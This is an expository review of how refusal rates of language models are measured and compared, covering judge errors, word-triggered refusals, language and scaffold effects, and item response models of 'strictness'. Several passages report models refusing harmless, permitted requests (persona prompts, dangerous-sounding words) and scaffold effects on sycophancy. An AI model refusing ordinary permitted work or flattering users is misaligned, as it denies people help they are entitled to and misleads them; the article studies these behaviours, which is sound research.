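# Separating value differences from measurement artifacts when comparing AI models' refusals

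## What can a gap in refusal rates between two models mean?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer requests. Their developers also train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and this is called a refusal. Models differ widely in how often they refuse. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 95%.

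Quite different mechanisms can produce the same pair of refusal rates, so the rates alone cannot show that two models differ in values, with one more opposed to misuse than the other.

### How answers become refusal rates

A study of refusals needs a set of prompts and a judge, which may be a person, a phrase-matching rule or another language model. The judge labels each answer "refused" or "complied", and the labels fill a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. In testing terms, each prompt is an item and each model is a respondent. Weidener and colleagues collected five answers from each model to each prompt, so a cell in their table can also hold the share of answers that were refusals. A model's refusal rate is the average of its row.

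Many requests have a target, meaning the person, group, country, organisation or object they concern. To test whether the target matters, researchers write a request with a slot for the target and change only what fills the slot. Weidener and colleagues followed this principle by building their prompts in sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of design work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a more dangerous organism, and on a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. But it is hard to keep everything else the same. In the sample set they print, the requested binding strength and the named software also differ between the human protein and the toxin, so a gap in refusals between targets could be partly due to wording.

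A refusal rate depends on which answers are counted as refusals. Weidener and colleagues had three language models rate each answer on a five-step scale: compliance, partial compliance with caveats, indirect refusal (the answer deflects or addresses a narrower task), direct refusal, and no usable response. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of all answers. Counting partial compliance and unusable responses as well raises the figure for the same answers to 47.3%.

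Papers differ on how to count an answer that opens by declining and then helps anyway. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts it as a refusal because its label records only whether a refusing sentence occurs. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses the same rule. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) classifies some answers as refusals even though they contain no refusing words, because they are too general to act on. Each of these rules is defensible, but refusal rates measured under different rules should not be ranked together.

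Judges also make plain mistakes. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) hand-checked 67 answers that a phrase-matching filter had flagged as refusals and found that 63 were real. The other four were substantive answers with a refusing phrase partway through. They included the only flagged answer from Gemma 3 and the only one from Mistral, so the filter's only recorded refusal for each of those models was false. A language model used as a judge can also fail to label an answer. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge's safety layer prevented it from labeling 34 of 800 answers.

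### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose that model A refuses 40 of 100 prompts and model B refuses 20.

Model A may be stricter than model B throughout. For example, if the prompts range from harmless to plainly dangerous, B might refuse the most dangerous fifth and A the most dangerous two fifths.

The gap could also arise because A reacts to one word. Suppose 25 of the prompts contain the word "kill", many of them about stopping a computer program. A refuses all 25, B refuses 5 of them, and each model refuses 15 of the remaining 75. The totals are again 40 and 20. Such reactions are well known. Weidener and colleagues point to XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, some of which models refused because they superficially resembled unsafe ones.

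The gap may come from the judge. For example, both models might refuse 20 of 100 prompts, but the judge might also label 20 of A's 80 answers as refusals because they are hedged.

Finally, some of A's recorded refusals may come from a filter, separate software that providers often use to block requests before the model processes them. If the filter blocks 25 of 100 prompts and A refuses 15 of the rest, the study records 40 refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026) separates system-level refusal, where the user receives an error message or nothing, from model-level refusal, where the model declines in its own words. Many studies merge them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records an error from Microsoft's Azure content filter as a refusal by OpenAI's o4-mini, though it flags the filter as the source. Weidener and colleagues also count filter blocks as direct refusals. Such blocks do not average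 out as noise. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, refusals varied systematically with the test condition, and some of the highest and lowest rankings rest on partial results for providers with filters.

The explanations come apart in what they predict.

| Explanation | Same requests, new wordings | New prompts | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is stricter throughout | Gap stays | Gap returns, mostly on requests of middling danger | No change of wording, scoring or access |
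| A reacts to one word | Gap closes where the word is gone | Gap grows with the share of prompts that contain the word | A synonym |
| The judge counts A's hedges | Gap stays if A still hedges | Gap returns wherever A hedges | A different scoring rule |
| A filter blocks requests | Gap moves with whatever the filter matches | Gap returns on subjects that the filter covers, harmless requests included | Access to the same model without the filter |

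Repeating the comparison with new prompts, the check most readers would ask for first, is a weak test because the gap can recur under all four explanations. To distinguish the explanations, researchers need to change the wording, the judge or the access route.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under stated conditions. A value difference is a difference between models' dispositions that depends on what is asked and persists across wordings, languages and settings. An artifact is a difference in refusals that comes from the prompt's form, the test set-up or the scoring. Of the four explanations, only the first describes a value difference. That doesn't make it more important than the others, since a user stopped by a filter still gets no answer. A model that refuses because of a particular word also has a stable tendency of a kind, but that tendency depends on vocabulary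 rather than on what the request is for.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyze the general problem for attack success rates. An attack, or jailbreak, is an attempt to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attempt worked. Most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing, so this rate is roughly one minus the refusal rate. Chouldechova and colleagues extend their argument to other evaluations, and it applies to refusals with little adjustment.

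They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a population of requests, a criterion for success and the test conditions. Two observed rates support a claim about two systems when two requirements hold. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each observed rate must be a sound estimate of its own probability, which they call measurement validity.

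One published comparison of two jailbreaks fails on coherence because the two scores were calculated differently. The 0.89 for one method came from the best of 392 answers per request, and the 0.31 for the other came from a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). The number of answers sampled can change refusal rates in the same way. If a model refuses each prompt 5% of the time, sampling one answer per prompt gives a refusal rate of about 5%. Sampling ten answers and counting a prompt as refused if any of them is a refusal gives about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

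Validity can fail even when prompts, settings and judge are identical. If r is a model's true refusal rate, a judge will on average report

observed rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r),

where TPR is the share of real refusals that the judge catches and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues give the equivalent formula for attacks, with an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The expected scores are nonetheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures for one system, against 90% and 30% for the other. Equal accuracy is therefore no protection. The hedging explanation is the same thing in miniature: with r = 0.2 and no missed refusals, an FPR of 0.25 for A alone gives 0.2 + 0.25 ×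 0.8 = 0.40.

Good judges reduce measurement error but don't eliminate it. The best of seven instruments in *Which Words a Model Fears* agreed with human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 answers, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%. At that instrument's error rates, a true refusal rate of 20% would be measured as about 24%. An error of that size has little effect on a ranking if it is the same for every model, but it can differ between models, so Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system. In one case they cite, two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful compliance.

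A comparison across different conditions may still reach the right conclusion by luck, but the two rates are then not evidence for it. Benchmarks usually don't meet the standard for a sound comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the definitions that benchmarks gave for what they measured, 47.8% were contested, and the paper lists "harmlessness" as an example.

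### What it takes to ascribe a disposition

Comparable rates still describe only what happened on one set of prompts, while calling A *disposed* to refuse more is a claim about what it would do on other prompts. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wine glass, which is fragile even while it sits unbroken on the shelf because it would break if something struck it hard enough. For any such claim to hold, properties of the object and its situation must together cause the behaviour, the disposition must come in degrees, and two objects must be comparable even if nobody has tested them in identical situations.

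Measurement then means holding the system fixed and varying the situation. Voudouris and colleagues want to estimate p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features of the context π and properties of the system θ. They call a disposition a capability if it varies with how demanding the task is, and a propensity if it varies with incentives. For disallowed advice, they suggest varying how much moral justification the user gives, how urgent or vulnerable the user's position seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. The result is a curve or surface, which a single percentage represents poorly. They compare benchmark averages to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting a temperature of 62.5% because five of them reacted. A's 40% refusal rate has the same problem, since adding 50 prompts that A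 answers would lower it to 27% without any change in A.

They also insist that a study name what it measures. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, although the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a study of a model behind a filter may legitimately measure either the model or the whole product, as long as it says which.

Voudouris and colleagues extend their criticism from averages to item response models, which estimate each AI model's strictness and each prompt's difficulty together from the table of answers. These estimates do not by themselves reveal a disposition either. If a prompt's difficulty means only that few AI models refuse it, the estimate for one AI model depends on which others are in the table. Voudouris and colleagues are criticizing purely data-driven uses, and they accept item response models where a theory predicts difficulty in advance.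 For refusals, that would mean rating how dangerous or how well justified each request is before looking at which AI models refused it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" more broadly, for any systematic tendency in a model's behaviour. They object that the usual single score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark and doesn't separate a propensity from capability or refusal mechanisms. In their model, each task has an ideal range for a propensity, and a system does badly above or below it. Refusal fits this well enough, since declining everything fails users and declining nothing fails other people.

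They test whether a measured propensity is real by checking whether it predicts behaviour elsewhere. They estimated tendencies such as risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, then used ratings of how far other tasks call on those tendencies to predict which questions a model would get right. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, adding these ratings to ratings of capability improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The effect is small, and none of the tendencies was strictness, but the same test can be applied to refusals. Anyone who says that A is stricter than B should be able to predict refusals on prompts that were not used in the estimate.

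### Whether models have values at all

Some researchers would question whether models have values at all. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes the view that a language model is a text generator with no evaluative core, a superposition of possible characters with no single stable identity. On that view, a refusal belongs to whichever character the prompt evoked. Ajayi and colleagues test the opposing claim, that coherent values emerge as models grow. They strengthen or weaken the feature that makes a statement attractive, in seven steps, and have the model choose between each version and a fixed alternative. If the model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. GPT-5.4 met this condition in 41.3% of cases without extended reasoning and in 58.6% with it. The test is strict, since one small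 dip in seven steps counts as failure, so the result does not show that the model's preferences are just noise. It is, however, evidence against treating a single choice as the expression of a settled value.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) raises a related doubt about surveys that match models to human cultures. Researchers who use these surveys assume that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design.

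Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), however, conclude in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that models do have values, which they define as the latent, stable preference structure behind a model's judgements. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Small changes in wording shifted the answers, but the answers varied around a stable centre, and the more advanced models had similar centres. A sceptic could accept these results and still not call that structure "values", especially as Zhang and colleagues attribute the shared centre to the way developers train models to be stable and controllable.

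Refusal gaps need explaining whichever side is right. One refusal ends the run in an automated research pipeline, as Weidener and colleagues point out, and whoever picks the model has to know whether the gap will recur on their own requests. A value difference, as defined above, is a gap that depends on what is asked and persists across changes of form. It doesn't require the models to have an inner life. Readers who still find the term too suggestive can use "propensities", which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends as less loaded than "alignment". Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that nobody can prove that models lack a trait such as personality, but researchers can check whether the measurement model behind a test fits the AI models' answers.

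In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, researchers call a question biased against a group only if members of both groups who match on the trait the test measures still answer it differently. Refusals can be checked the same way, by comparing A and B on each prompt after adjusting for how strict each model is overall. The suspect prompts are those where the gap is larger or smaller than the models' overall strictness predicts.

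## How much do refusals change when only the wording or the test set-up changes?

Comparing two models prompt by prompt only works if each model responds to the same prompt reasonably consistently. Researchers have tested this by changing the random seed, the server, single words, the language, the surrounding software and the judge, while keeping the model and, as far as possible, the meaning of the request the same. Refusals changed every time, by between a fraction of a percentage point and about fifty points.

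### Asking the same thing again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The study ran each request at four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random picks), and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, 12.6% to 23.6% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9% to 12.0% still did.

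The judge causes some of those flips. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model had given five identical answers. The judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama 3.1, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 don't come from the model. The flip rate also depends on the number of labels. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped, but merging partial help with refusal cut that to 11.4%.

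Refusal labels change mostly on borderline requests. If a request is called unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

This makes a single answer poor evidence, but it can't produce a large gap between models over hundreds of prompts. If a model refused at random half the time on a fifth of the 876 prompts, chance would typically move its refusal rate by less than one percentage point (√(175 × 0.25) ≈ 6.6 prompts). The strictest and most lenient of Larsen's four models were 14 points apart, at 92.5% and 78.5%.

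The flips at temperature 0 probably come from small differences in rounding. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which occasionally changes the word the model chooses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of 1 to 32. On three small models, 0.51% of the labels changed on safety prompts, which included questions about bias as well as harmful requests. A reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and judged 17 to be genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as when a model had only reworded its refusal. That lowers the estimate to about 0.16%, though it rests on one person's reading.

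Across 15 models, the uncorrected flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect prompts with arithmetic that gives the same result at any batch size, and the number of flips fell from 22 on the standard server to zero. These rates are much lower than Larsen's, partly because Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any one of five answers gets a different label. Batching has too small an effect to explain a gap of more than two or three percentage points.

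### Changing a word

Wording has much larger effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested eight open-weight models on harmless requests that sound dangerous and that the models tended to refuse. Replacing the word that pushed each request hardest toward refusal with a synonym not associated with harm lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points.

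The new word may also have changed the request. A language model that had no part in writing the swaps classified 61% of them as asking for the same thing, compared with 86% of the swaps of unimportant words. On the swaps that passed this check, the effect was 2 to 16 points. Part of the headline effect may therefore be a reasonable response to a milder request, but a sizeable part remains in most of the models.

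When the same experimenters appended an unrelated harm word to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. People are bad at guessing which words will lower refusals. Two dozen hand-picked words from classes such as "educational" and "professional" did not lower them in Qwen3.5-4B, whereas "poetic" lowered them by 36 points on harmful requests.

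These sensitivities are only partly the same across models. The experimenters ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly each one pushes a model toward refusing. Rankings from different models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A benchmark that uses many of those 60 words will raise refusals in all of them, while one that uses other charged words will make some models look stricter than others.

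*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller disturbances, such as typos, stray spaces and quotation marks around the prompt. It measured accuracy on test questions rather than refusals, so the pattern is useful here but the effect sizes don't carry over. Typos and other damage to words lowered accuracy by similar amounts in all eight models, between 6.5 and 9.4 points for the worst variant. Padding the prompt with extra characters lowered accuracy by less than 1 point for GPT-5 and more than 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

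Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation changed the ranking of six open-weight models little (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original order), while padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed it more (0.63 to 0.67). A single change of this kind altered the ranking in 63% of cases, but that figure overstates the effect because it counts swaps between nearly tied models.

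### Personas and answer formats

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is, and asked how a certain kind of person would label it. They used 15 such personas and nine versions of the prompt, made up of three phrasings in each of three answer formats. The formats let the model answer freely, asked for only a label, or told it that it had to pick one of the options. There were too many combinations to run them all, so they drew random ones for each text.

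On the offensiveness task, mentioning a persona raised the refusal rate by about 17 percentage points in Qwen1.5-32B and 13 in Gemma2-9B, while six of the models almost never refused with or without one. The rate also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% across models and tasks for "a Black person" and 4.2% for "an able-bodied person".

The answer format had an even larger effect in some models. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed a free answer, but only 17% across all three formats. Since each format made up about a third of the prompts, nearly all of its refusals must have come from the free format. The same is true of Gemma2-9B, which refused 40% of free-format prompts and 13% overall. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also list Llama2-13B as an example of more refusals under the free format, but it refused 74% of those prompts and 87% overall, which suggests that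 it refused more when forced to give a label. A study that used only forced answers would find almost no refusals in Qwen1.5-32B and many in Llama2-13B.

The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the prompt. This ranking comes from a sensitivity index, which for a yes-or-no outcome measures how far the refusal rate moves, on average, once one factor is known. The model's top rank is reassuring for anyone comparing models. The prompt's low rank is less reassuring than it looks, because the index averages over all 16 models, including those that hardly ever refuse and have little room to react.

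### Changing the language

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 short sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity, and GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about "a Black person".

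Zhang, Njuguna and Feng take this as a sign that English wording triggers the refusals. This is plausible and fits the synonym experiments, but two weaknesses make the exact zero less certain. Google Translate produced the Swahili prompts, and native speakers found systematic errors in them, such as a literal rendering of "mixed-race", so some prompts differed from the English ones in more than language. The paper also describes how a judge labeled stereotypes and sentiment but not how refusals were detected. A search for English refusal phrases, for example, would miss a refusal written in Swahili.

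### Changing the software around the model

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that adds steps such as splitting up a task or having a second copy of the model check the answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models directly and inside three scaffolds, following a plan registered in advance. It collected 62,808 answers and analyzed 60,112 after exclusions. The questions came from four benchmarks, one of which measures refusals using 375 safe prompts that a model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should decline.

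In results pooled over models and benchmarks, two of the scaffolds lowered safety scores by 0.8 points each, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The third, map-reduce, lowered them by 7.3 points. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers. Much of the drop occurred because the parts usually lacked the multiple-choice options, so the model was answering a different kind of question.

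The pooled figures average out large changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), an earlier account of the same study, gives the starting points as 49.0% and 11.0%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 38 points to about 2. Changing the answer format also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score on multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 had the best on open ones, although the two formats also used different scoring methods.

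There is less evidence about refusal than about sycophancy, which is a separate behavior. Gringras had predicted that a scaffold with a critic, a second copy of the model that checks answers for safety, would cause more refusals of safe prompts. According to the earlier account, it caused fewer. All the results for Opus 4.6 call for caution because Gringras built the test software mainly with that model. Gringras asks for an independent team to replicate the work using a different model.

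### Changing the judge

Gringras calculated that using a keyword search instead of a language model to label the refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Wording can also bias language models used as judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models on pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, asking which answer was safer or whether they tied. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one opened with an apology and a statement that it could not respond, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favored the plain one by 49. Only Command R Plus was close to neutral.

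In a second test, closer to practice, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all the answers from one of them. This shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers shifted win rates by up to 29 points. Researchers can easily correct for order by showing each pair both ways round and averaging the results. Apologies are harder to correct for, because some models apologize more than others and the judge then favors those models for their phrasing. The judges were 2024 models choosing between answers, so the numbers don't apply directly to a current judge that labels one answer at a time. The judges that agreed best with human raters were not always the most robust, so checking agreement with people is not enough.

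In Larsen's data, two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, labeled refusals in the same 35,005 answers from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B under the same instructions. They agreed on 89.1%. The Llama judge counted 87.0% of the answers as refusals and the Claude judge 80.4%. Larsen's totals imply that switching from the Claude judge to the Llama judge raises the refusal rate by about 4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by nearly 10 for Qwen 2.5.

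### Which artifacts cancel in a comparison

An artifact can distort two refusal rates without distorting the gap between them. Suppose that model m's refusal rate under condition c has three parts:

R(m, c) = M(m) + C(c) + I(m, c),

where M is the model's own level, C is the shift that the condition causes in every model, and I is any further shift that it causes in this model only. The gap between models A and B under the same condition is then

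R(A, c) − R(B, c) = M(A) − M(B) + I(A, c) − I(B, c).

The shared part, C, has canceled out, but the model-specific part, I, remains and can be mistaken for a difference in values. To find out which kind of artifact is present, researchers can test both models under both conditions and check whether the gap between them changes.

| What changed | Model A's refusals | Model B's refusals | Gap, A minus B | Source |
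|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm word added at the start | Qwen3.5-4B: 22% to 59% | Qwen3.5-27B: 22% to 59% | 0 to 0 points | *Which Words a Model Fears* |
| Harm word added at the end | Qwen3.5-0.8B: 10% to 20% | Llama-3.2-3B: 3% to 32% | 7 to −12 points | *Which Words a Model Fears* |
| English to Swahili | GPT-5.2: 3.4% to 0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0% to 0% | 3.4 to 0 points | Zhang, Njuguna and Feng |
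| Claude judge to Llama judge | Qwen 2.5 7B: 81% to 91% | Llama 3.1 8B: 79% to 83% | 2 to 8 points | Larsen |

A harm word at the start of the prompt raises refusals by 37 points in both of the larger Qwen models, so it doesn't distort a comparison between them. The same kind of word at the end reverses which of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Llama-3.2-3B refuses more. Whether an artifact is shared or model-specific therefore depends on which models are compared, and checking one pair doesn't rule out a distortion in another.

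Averages over many models don't show how a change in wording or set-up affects each model. In Gringras's study, the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, yet one scaffold nearly erased the sycophancy gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

Artifacts shared by both models don't cancel out when their refusal rates come from different set-ups. Scoring each model with a different one of Larsen's two judges would alone add more than 6 points to the gap between the rates.

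Whether two models shift by the same amount depends on the scale used. In another of the synonym experiments, Qwen3.5-4B refused 93% of the original prompts and Llama-3.2-3B refused 13%. After the swap, Qwen's rate fell by 28 percentage points and Llama's by 5, but Llama lost a larger share of its original refusals (about 40%, against 30% for Qwen). A model that refuses 13% of prompts cannot fall by 28 points, so an artifact can look model-specific in raw refusal rates merely because the models started from different levels.

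## Is there one tendency to refuse, and how is it estimated?

Item response models account for AI models' different starting refusal rates by using odds, the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying. In the synonym experiment from *Which Words a Model Fears*, the swap cut Qwen3.5-4B's odds of refusing to about a seventh of their original value but left Llama-3.2-3B's at more than half. Measured in odds, the swap affected Qwen much more, a difference that was unclear from the raw rates.

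*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes item response models as latent factor models, which explain many observed answers by a few unobserved traits. For refusals, the simplest version assumes a single trait, strictness. Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether one trait is enough.

### From refusal rates to strictness

The simplest formula is the Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch:

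P(refuse) = σ(θ − b).

Here θ (theta) is the strictness of the AI model and b is the difficulty of the prompt, the strictness at which a model refuses it half the time. b is low for a prompt that nearly every model refuses, such as a plain request for bomb-making instructions, and high for one that only the strictest models refuse. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. If one model is one unit stricter than another, its odds of refusing any given prompt are about 2.7 times the other's.

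Under this formula, every prompt counts equally, so the number of refusals contains all the information about a model's strictness. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives this property as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. If the Rasch model is right, a plain refusal rate is a good summary, and two models that refuse the same number of prompts from the same set are equally strict, whichever prompts they refused.

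The two-parameter formula drops the assumption that prompts count equally:

P(refuse) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The new term, a, is the prompt's discrimination. When a is large, the chance of refusal rises steeply with a model's strictness around b, so the prompt separates stricter from more lenient models well. Strict and lenient models refuse a prompt about equally often when its a is close to zero, so a model's response to it is little evidence of how strict the model is.

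The table applies this formula to two models, one with θ = 1 and the other with θ = 0.

| Prompt | Refusal rate at θ = 1 | Refusal rate at θ = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = −2 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| a = 1.5, b = 0 | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| a = 1.5, b = 2 | 18% | 5% | 13 points |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

The same difference in strictness gives a gap of 32 points on a prompt with b = 0 and about 13 points on one with b = 2. In all three rows with a = 1.5, the stricter model's odds of refusing are about 4.5 (e¹·⁵) times the other model's. A benchmark's choice of prompts can therefore shrink or widen a gap in refusal rates without any change in the models.

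Prompts seem to differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both formulas to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. A standard statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight. BIC, which heavily penalizes extra parameters, still favored the simpler Rasch formula on seven, so using it is defensible when there are few AI models to compare.

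### Estimating strictness and difficulty together

Researchers see only the table of refusals and have to estimate θ, a and b from it. These estimates depend on each other, because a prompt is difficult if even strict models comply with it, and a model is strict if it refuses difficult prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a common method, marginal maximum likelihood. A program searches for the values of a and b that make the observed table most probable, averaging over the plausible values of θ. It then estimates each model's θ from that model's answers.

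The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every θ and every b changes no prediction. Researchers usually fix the scale by assuming that strictness follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A θ of 1 therefore gives a model's position relative to other models and to the assumptions of the fit, not an absolute amount of caution, and it cannot be compared with a θ of 1 from another study. Researchers also add assumptions that keep the parameter a from growing without limit when a prompt happens to split the models perfectly. These assumptions matter most when there are few models.

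In return, they can compare models that answered different prompts, as long as the prompts' difficulties are on the same scale. Raw refusal rates do not allow this, because one model may have received harder prompts.

The formula also shows which prompts are worth asking. A prompt's information about a model is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of refusing. Information is highest when P is 50% and falls toward zero when the answer is nearly certain. For a model at θ = 0, a prompt with a = 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information at b = 0 and 0.10 at b = 2. If strictness follows the standard bell curve, the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of 1 plus the total information. Twenty prompts at b = 0 give a standard error of about 0.29, and twenty at b = 2 give about 0.57.

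In adaptive testing, software picks the most informative prompt for a model, updates its estimate of θ after the answer, and then picks the next prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten prompts chosen this way to reproduce the full rankings on three benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

### When nearly every answer is safe

Strictness estimates are most useful where models' raw scores are close together near the top of the scale. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to six benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 models. They estimated a general "safety ability" from safe answers, which on most of these benchmarks include refusals. On every benchmark, this estimate ranked the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

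On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 items from people's attempts to draw out harmful answers, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart in estimated ability.

Some of that spread is informative. A score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers in 1,000 and a score of 99.9% means one, which matters to anyone who runs a model millions of times. But the scores differ by only 42 answers. If a judge mislabeled about 4% of one model's safe answers as unsafe, the same gap would appear between two models that behaved identically, and the logistic scale would magnify the judge's error.

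The unit also depends heavily on the fit. Spagliardi and colleagues assumed an average ability of 0, but at least 67 of the 77 models had estimated abilities above 1. They warn that the estimated properties of the prompts depend on the models tested and are not intrinsic to the prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues' short tests work well on some benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full set. On HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, random prompts did about as well as adaptively chosen ones. When a short test reproduces the full ranking, that is evidence that the benchmark contains redundant prompts. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark measures a single trait, because a few well-chosen prompts can also reproduce a ranking based on a mixture of traits. They also note that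 a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable in other ways.

### What differs between models across eight benchmarks

The study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is the largest test of how many traits there are. They collected one answer per prompt from up to 192 models, at temperature 0. They dropped prompts with no usable variation between models, which left 5,067 of the original 5,255. The analysis of traits used the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining prompt.

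They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight scores. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could produce the correlations between the scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

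Refusal strictness links scores on three sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark) with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard scores, which are higher when a model answers more requests. So models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness here means a general readiness to refuse, and a high value does not show that a model is good at telling the two kinds of request apart.

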